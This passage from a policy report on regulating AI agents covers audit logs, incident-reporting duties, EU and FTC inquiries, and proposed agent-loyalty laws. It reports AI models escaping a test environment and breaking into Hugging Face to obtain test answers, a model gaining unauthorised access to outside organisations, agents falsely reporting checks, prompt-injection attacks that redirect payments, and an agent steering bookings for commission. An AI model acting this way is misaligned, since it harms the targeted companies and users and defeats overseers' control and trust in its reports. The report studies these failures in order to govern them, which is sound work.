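Without a record of the extracted text, an investigator would see a payment to the wrong account but not the reason for it, and might suspect the office manager. Without a record of the permission, nobody could tell the agent's actions from those of the manager whose log-in it originally shared. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a log of every change to an agent's identity or privileges. At the furniture firm, that log should cover edits to the supplier file.

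Keeping a copy of everything an agent reads conflicts with data minimisation. One compromise is to log only a hash of each document, which is a short code calculated from the file. An altered file would produce a different hash. If an agent reads an invoice in a mailbox, for example, the invoice stays there, and an investigator can later use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read, provided nobody has deleted it.

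Since the AI Act doesn't require logs for the purchasing agent, the furniture firm should agree in its contract who keeps the log, for how long, and how quickly the software company must hand over a copy.

### Why an accurate log can mislead

A log shows which credentials an agent used, but not whose instructions it was following. In the timber merchant fraud, every log entry could be accurate and look routine. The six cyber agencies warn that automated detection has the same limitation. Detection tools learn what normal behaviour looks like, and an attacker using a trusted agent's identity may not depart from it until late in the attack.

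The agent's account is also weak evidence, because a misled model may falsely report that it verified the bank details. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. A small firm can do a simple version of this by comparing its bank statement with the supplier file each week. The invoice cannot alter either record as long as the agent cannot edit the supplier file.

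A firm's log does not record every action. If an agent sends a document to an outside translation service, the log shows the request but not what the service did with the document. An attacker may also try to delete logs to destroy evidence, so the agencies want software to hold any deletion request until a person approves it.

### Why long logs are hard to use

The model receives its earlier input again at every step, so a log that stores the full input each time quickly fills with copies. Suppose the starting instructions are s tokens long and each step adds a tokens. Over n calls, the log stores ns + an(n − 1)/2 tokens. With s at 2,000 and a at 1,000, the nine calls for one packaging invoice produce 54,000 tokens. A programming task with 200 calls produces about 20 million, of which only about 200,000 are new. Storing each piece of text once would make the programming log about a hundred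 times smaller without losing any information.

Even a compact log may be too long for a person to read. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's record of the attack had more than 17,000 events. A person who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 94 hours. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

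The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Other firms may want to set up such a model before an incident. Because an attacker wrote part of the log, it could also contain a prompt injection that manipulates the model reading it.

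### Who must report what

Data breach rules apply whether or not an agent was involved. Three further sets of rules deal specifically with AI.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | The system's developer, to the national authority where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
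| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The model's developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same list of harms | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

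All three are binding, but not all are in use yet. The duty for high-risk systems will take practical effect in December 2027. A deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the developer immediately, and then the authority.

For the most capable models, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it promise to file a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

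SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in one of several specified ways;
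- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The public cannot request the reports themselves, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

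### Failures that nobody has to report

Most of the harm described so far falls below all of these thresholds.

| Failure | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent pays £1,480 to a thief | No | No | No |
| A refund agent wrongly refuses 300 customers | No | Very unlikely | No |
| A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, from December 2027 | Possibly, if the model is the cause | No |
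| A hijacked agent shuts down part of a power grid | Yes, if the agent is high-risk | Yes, if the model is the cause | Only if people are hurt or the losses are enormous |

Small losses can add up unnoticed. If the timber merchant's invoice worked against 500 customers of the same software company, they would lose £740,000 between them, but each would see only its own loss of £1,480. The software company might spot the pattern, but Article 73 would not require it to tell anyone, because the purchasing agent is not high-risk. The AI laboratory might have to report serious harm to property if it knew that its model was involved, but it probably wouldn't know.

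Near misses are also mostly exempt from reporting. If the office manager notices the strange account number and stops the payment, the attack may never appear in any official count, even though the same text could succeed elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) names its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research prototype.

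The early dates below come from a summary by the security company Rescana.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agent tries to leave OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face contains it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its own records |
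| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds details, including the use of four accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings |

Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement and published a 23-page account in late July, which Fortune (2026) compared to a strange science fiction novel. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

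OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice for a week. The two accounts are compatible. The incident shows why one side's log may not be enough, since Hugging Face could list thousands of the attacker's actions but could not identify the attacker until OpenAI came forward.

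It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The AI Act's definition requires serious harm, and having to rebuild some servers and replace passwords may not qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a better fit because it expressly covers cyberattacks. Nobody died and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion, so the only California category that might apply is deceiving a developer, and it is debatable whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deception.

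Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). OpenAI may still have met its deadline. If it became aware of the incident on 18 July, the code gave it until 23 July, two days after the blog post. But a deadline that runs from awareness doesn't penalise a developer for taking a week to notice an incident, so the duty to monitor matters at least as much as the duty to report.

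Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that summer. During testing, one of its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool was one of Binance's own. Segal considered this the only new element, because the other steps needed no AI.

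The theft was more than six times California's $1 billion threshold, but SB 53 probably did not require a report. For cyberattacks and thefts, the law applies to models that act without meaningful human oversight, and people planned this theft. Any duty to report would also have fallen on the developer of the underlying model, not on Binance. An exchange has other reasons to report a theft this large to the police and financial regulators, but those reports may not explain what the AI tool did.

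Somebody else's agent attacked Hugging Face, but the furniture firm's position is closer to that of Binance, which had to worry about its own agent. Logs are most likely to be misleading in cases like Binance's, because the hijacked tool is supposed to be on the network.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm,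 which represents model developers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

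By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

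As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings. It may open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

#### What the Commission can compel

A developer that ignores a formal request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

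If documents are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which is binding and took effect on 10 August, lets it demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot see what they are testing.

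The Commission can use these powers before it opens proceedings, so opening them is mainly a step toward a fine. The developer would then receive preliminary findings, have access to the Commission's file, and have at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases that threaten serious harm, the Commission can block a model from the market before proceedings begin. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt the Commission to act by issuing an alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel.

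#### What stands in its way

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that lawyers have questioned the Commission's authority over the incidents for this reason, while people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

The exemption looks stronger for OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but the attack was on Hugging Face's real systems. It would be odd if a developer had fewer duties because its model attacked another company by accident.

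Timing is another difficulty, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. That argument would not cover failures that continued into August or a misleading answer in October.

The Commission also cannot demand records that a company never made. If a test environment did not log what a model read and did, an investigator has to rely on whatever other evidence remains.

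The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports a somewhat higher figure that Virkkunen gave in a reply to a member of the European Parliament: more than 40 staff in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Either team would be small for examining several of the world's most complex models at once. The Office has added channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which should help it find problems but will also add to its work.

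National authorities, which will receive the reports about high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

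The FTC can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Because it has no federal AI statute to rely on, the FTC has to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, for example that a company falsely told customers its agents ran in secure conditions. A break-in at another company does not by itself prove unfairness or deception.

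The FTC's penalties are also weaker at first, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. These orders can last for 20 years and require regular outside audits, so they can still change how a company works.

The UK's ICO has made enquiries about agents too, but only into how they handle personal data.

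### What developers publish without being asked

Investigators can obtain unpublished documents, but customers choosing an agent have to rely on what developers publish, which is very little for most agents.

Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with the developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that the researchers classed as having the highest levels of autonomy.

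Some developers may test thoroughly and keep the results private, so a lack of published results does not prove that no testing was done. The Index also describes the market at the end of 2025, and developers have released many new agents since. The distinction between a model and an agent still matters, because an AI laboratory may publish a long safety report on its model while the software company that connects the model to a bank account publishes nothing about the combination. The furniture maker cannot learn from the laboratory's report whether the finished product will pay an account that is not in the supplier file.

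## Proposals for laws written for agents

A consumer whose personal AI agent books a hotel usually cannot find out whether the hotel paid the agent's developer. In 2026 a US senator and several researchers proposed laws to address such conflicts of interest. Other American bills would require testing or outside audits of AI models. None of these proposals is in force. China's government has issued a national policy on agents and several related measures of varying legal weight.

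### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of his *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) on 29 June. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agents. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it is now with the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

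The June draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, in fields such as shopping, social media and personal finance. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competitors equivalent access. Under such a law, Amazon could not have refused a registered shopping agent outright, as it tried to refuse Perplexity's.

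In return, agents would owe their users duties like those that lawyers and trustees owe to the people they act for. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) calls these duties "fiduciary-like". An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions. It could use personal data only to provide the service, and never for advertising. Users could not waive any of these duties, even by contract.

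The FTC would enforce the law. A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a first offence if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. The FTC generally cannot do this now. The draft would also require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty is currently more than $50,000 per violation, so a company that wronged 1,000 users could in theory owe over $50 million. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue.

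### When an agent picks the hotel that pays its developer

Suppose a consumer in Chicago asks her agent to book two nights in Boston for under $250 a night. The agent finds two suitable hotels.

| | Harbour Hotel | Station Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Price for two nights | $360 | $460 |
| Guest rating | 4.6 out of 5 | 4.2 out of 5 |
| Commission to the agent's developer | None | 15%, or $69 |

The agent books the Station Hotel, which loses her $100 so that the developer can earn $69. She never sees the other offer, and because the price is within her limit, a signed mandate would show nothing wrong.

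The FTC might already be able to act, particularly if the company advertised that its agent finds the best deals. But *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), notes that the FTC's AI cases in 2024 targeted exaggerated marketing claims, not conflicts of interest.

The June draft would make the case easier. She could reasonably expect her agent not to pay $100 more for a worse-rated hotel, and disclosing commissions in the terms of service would not excuse the developer. Commissions would remain legal. Senator Mark Warner suggests that affiliate links could be acceptable if the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. The developer could therefore keep the $69 if the Station Hotel suited her better, perhaps because she had an early train.

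The drafting needs work, though. The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself, but the commission on a steered booking goes to a company. It also places the duty of loyalty on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The company must take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents compliant, and the draft holds it responsible for violations that form a pattern or practice. A company that steers thousands of bookings would therefore be liable, but one whose agent makes a single ruinous choice might not be if its general precautions were reasonable.

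#### Putting the duty on companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for both the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. They doubt that courts would impose this duty under existing agency law, so Congress would have to create it.

The duty would impose at least four obligations on companies. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's choices. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

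According to the brief, disclosure alone would not be enough because a user may never see the options the agent rejected. In one of its examples, an agent books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. The brief's proposals would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so they would not cover hotel bookings at first.

The two proposals also differ on whether a company may use an agent's data for advertising. The Stanford brief would allow it with the user's informed consent, while the June draft bans it outright. The ban looks better for agents, since people who approve permission requests without reading them will probably approve this use the same way.

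The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against corporate concentration, wants AI agents that do the work of human agents, such as estate agents, to owe traditional fiduciary duties. Its *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a report by its senior fellow Sally Hubbard, who worries that an agent buying an airline ticket may have more information than the airline about what the traveller would pay. Hubbard also recommends audits and measures to promote competition. Competition would help consumers only if they could tell which agents were loyal.

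#### How anyone would prove disloyalty

The developer of the hotel agent could reply that the Station Hotel was closer to the centre. Goodman warns that an agent's mistake about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing, because people weigh price against quality, convenience and other factors. The agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence of which occurred.

An auditor could learn more by sending the same request 1,000 times with the commission and 1,000 times without it. If the agent picks the Station Hotel in 70% of the runs with a commission and 40% of those without, the commission is influencing it, whatever reason it gives. The June draft would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to assess agents periodically, and they could run tests like this. Someone other than the customer has to do it because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, victims rarely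 notice disloyalty and usually lose too little to sue.

### Registration, testing and reporting

The June draft would require providers to register with the FTC before their agents use a platform's interface, because a duty of loyalty doesn't help much if nobody can identify the company behind an agent. Registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones.

The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear on whether the agent could use platforms during that time. If it could, a dishonest provider might have six months of access before anyone checked it. A hobbyist who runs an agent only for herself would also count as a provider and have to register.

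Registration alone would not make an agent traceable. The draft would require NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying agents and revoking their authority, but Genasci Smith and colleagues found nothing that would require companies to follow those standards. They suggest making compliance a condition of registration, which seems an easy improvement.

Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, that would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The bill would cover the AI laboratory whose model runs the furniture firm's purchasing agent, but probably not the software company that connected that model to a bank account.

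Some state bills focus on model developers too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Illinois's SB 3261 and Michigan's HB 4668 would require developers to hire outside auditors to check whether they follow their own safety or security plans. A developer could pass such an audit even if its plan never mentioned prompt injection.

State AI laws have mostly covered subjects other than agents. Steptoe (2026) lists laws on AI developers and deployers that Illinois, New York and Virginia had enacted by 3 August, but none has a title about agents. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 14 states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products by mid-year.

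The Stanford brief makes the proposal that most directly addresses everyday failures. Developers and deployers of consumer-facing agents would have to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for worse incidents. They would have to report an agent that deleted a user's emails against instructions, but an identical British rule still wouldn't cover the £1,480 payment to a thief, because the purchasing agent serves a business.

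### China's measures

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a document on AI agents, usually called the Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers it the country's first systematic attempt to govern agents in their own right. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as implementation guidelines. Chinese "opinions" of this kind set the direction for officials and industry, and normally carry no fines of their own.

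The policy is meant to promote the use of agents as well as control them. China Policy, citing the business outlet Caixin, links it to a government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. Several other measures came before and after it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| March | Limits on the agent software OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises | Official restrictions on those organisations |
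| 8 May | Implementation Opinions on agents | Government policy |
| July | Industry pact on personal data that agents handle | Voluntary |
| 15 July | Interim measures on AI services that imitate people | Binding |
| September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Probably guidance, like earlier versions |
| 4 November | Industry convention on developing agents | Voluntary |

The OpenClaw restrictions respond most directly to prompt injection, which Genasci Smith and colleagues list among the authorities' reasons for imposing them. The restrictions limit where organisations may use an agent, so nobody has to prove that the software can resist every attack.

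Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments on AI agents. The China Internet Association released a data protection pact in July, which Baidu joined, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The November convention has 20 founders, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, and a research institute under the industry ministry led the work. Its eight measures include verifying agents, improving security and protecting users, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Although the convention is voluntary, companies may take it more seriously because of the ministry's connection to it.

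*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the September framework extends to agents and open-source models. Tighter rules for hardware may follow. On 6 November, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (中新网, 2026) reported that the industry ministry would strengthen its control over which agent devices may connect to telecoms networks.

### Does a right of access help attackers?

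Security guidance advises firms to give an agent as little access as possible, but the AI AGENT Act would give consumers' agents a right to extensive access, including on sites where strangers write much of the text. A seller could hide instructions in a product description, and an agent that reads them might change a delivery address or buy from the wrong shop.

The danger grows with the number of platforms an agent can use. If it can both read from and act on each of them, hostile text on one can lead to harm on any other. For example, a review on a shopping site could make the agent send money from the user's bank account. With n platforms there are n(n − 1) such routes between them, which means two routes for two platforms and 30 for six.

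An official interface might still be safer than letting agents log in with their users' passwords. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Many agents could therefore keep using the old method even if consumers gain a safer one.

The June draft never mentions prompt injection. It handles the conflict indirectly, by letting platforms refuse agents for security reasons under FTC supervision:

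1. The platform sets privacy and security standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and files them with the FTC, which publishes them.
2. If an agent fails to meet the standards, the platform may block it. It must give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which becomes public after the removal of sensitive details.
3. The provider has 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform may keep the agent out until the provider shows that it has done so.
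4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information that the platform submitted.

This is a reasonable start, because a platform can refuse an agent it has good reason to distrust. It may also revoke access for an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". That could cover an agent that attackers keep hijacking, but the security standards would have to deal with the first attack.

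It is hard to define a reasonable standard. A platform could exclude every competitor by demanding proof that an agent can never follow hidden instructions, because no developer can supply that proof. Platforms that sell their own agents would have an incentive to do this. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a platform might keep a new competitor out through the Christmas shopping season even if its reason was bad.

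Standards that software can enforce would be fairer. For example, a shop could require the customer's own confirmation before any agent changes the delivery address or password. The FTC could write such limits itself, because the draft lets it set special terms for areas where access threatens privacy, financial security or personal safety. It could also require platforms to separate sellers' free text from prices and other data in the interface. The draft does not expressly require platforms to keep hostile text away from the agents they admit.

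It also does not settle who pays after an attack. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The June draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes, but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers whose agents buy the wrong thing.

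### The case against a law for agents

Existing law applies to agents. UK Finance, which represents 300 banking and finance firms, made this argument to the DRCF, the UK regulators' joint forum. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) argues that laws not tied to a particular technology provide a strong foundation, and that "in principle" agents need no different treatment. A bank that misleads a customer breaks the same rule whether it uses an agent, a leaflet or a person.

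Nair's *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* contrasts the bill with the FTC's position that existing law is sufficient. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked Congress to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

Early rules can also be wrong about the technology. UK Finance warns against premature guidance, let alone legislation, and prefers discussions between firms and regulators. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every action, it would have prohibited the automated checks that Claude Code adopted as its default a year later. In Colorado, haste wasted at least some of the work that companies had done to prepare for a broad AI law enacted in 2024. The state repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

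The AI AGENT Act carries the same risk, because it assumes that the technology it needs will be developed. Goodman notes that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did something, and sees this as one reason for releasing a discussion draft. She does not consider the problem fatal if public institutions can push developers to improve. But she doubts how independent the FTC would be, since the Supreme Court decided in 2026 that the president may dismiss its commissioners. An agency that can deregister agents could use that power to favour some companies over others.

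A law for agents needs to define "agent", and companies can design products to fall outside the definition. China's Implementation Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution", in the translation by the World Internet Conference (2026). If a system must have all five capabilities to count as an agent, a developer could avoid the definition by removing the system's memory.

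The June draft defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Read literally, this definition excludes a secretive agent with unlimited access, which would therefore owe its user no duties under the draft. The FTC would presumably resist that reading. Such an agent also could not claim the right of access, but a browser-based agent may not need that right.

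Even the word "agent" causes confusion. When China's measures on AI services that imitate people took effect in July, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen shut down their personalised "agents". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that some users objected because the agents had been long-term companions. Many of these agents were evidently characters to talk to rather than software that carries out tasks. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which tracked 210 bills in 42 US states, also identifies uncertain definitions as a central problem.

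### Gaps that existing law leaves

These are good arguments against a general legal code for agents, but they are weaker against narrow laws, because existing law can apply to an agent without settling what should happen.

UK Finance concedes much of this. Its members do not know who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad decision for a customer, how much human oversight regulators expect, or whether using an agent affects the test for gross negligence in the UK's reimbursement scheme for bank transfer fraud. It favours reviewing some payment rules and asks whether the rules on financial advice can adapt. The uncertainty is real, even though banks would gain if technology companies carried more responsibility.

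UK regulators have also acknowledged gaps. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April, a month after agreeing that existing regimes cover agents, the DRCF described the challenges as outpacing existing oversight and said liability, consent and user control were becoming less clear. Firms had asked for coordination between regulators and for rules based on outcomes and tied to an agent's level of autonomy. The DRCF's two positions are compatible, because a regulator can be sure that consumer law covers a shopping agent and still be unable to say whether a customer consented to a particular purchase.

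Discussions between firms and regulators may clear up some of these points, but they cannot create new legal duties. The hotel commission is a good candidate for legislation because the customer cannot see it, competition will not reliably remove it, and past enforcement has focused on false advertising. Access to platforms is another, because a court can decide whether Amazon may block one browser but is poorly equipped to design a secure interface for every shop.

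Such laws would be harder to evade if they depended on what a company does for its users instead of how its software works. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose comes close, because it applies whenever an agent acts with a user's delegated authority. But a developer could still have the agent show only the Station Hotel and wait for the customer to press "confirm", then argue that she made the decision herself. The duty should therefore cover choosing which offers a customer sees as well as paying for one.
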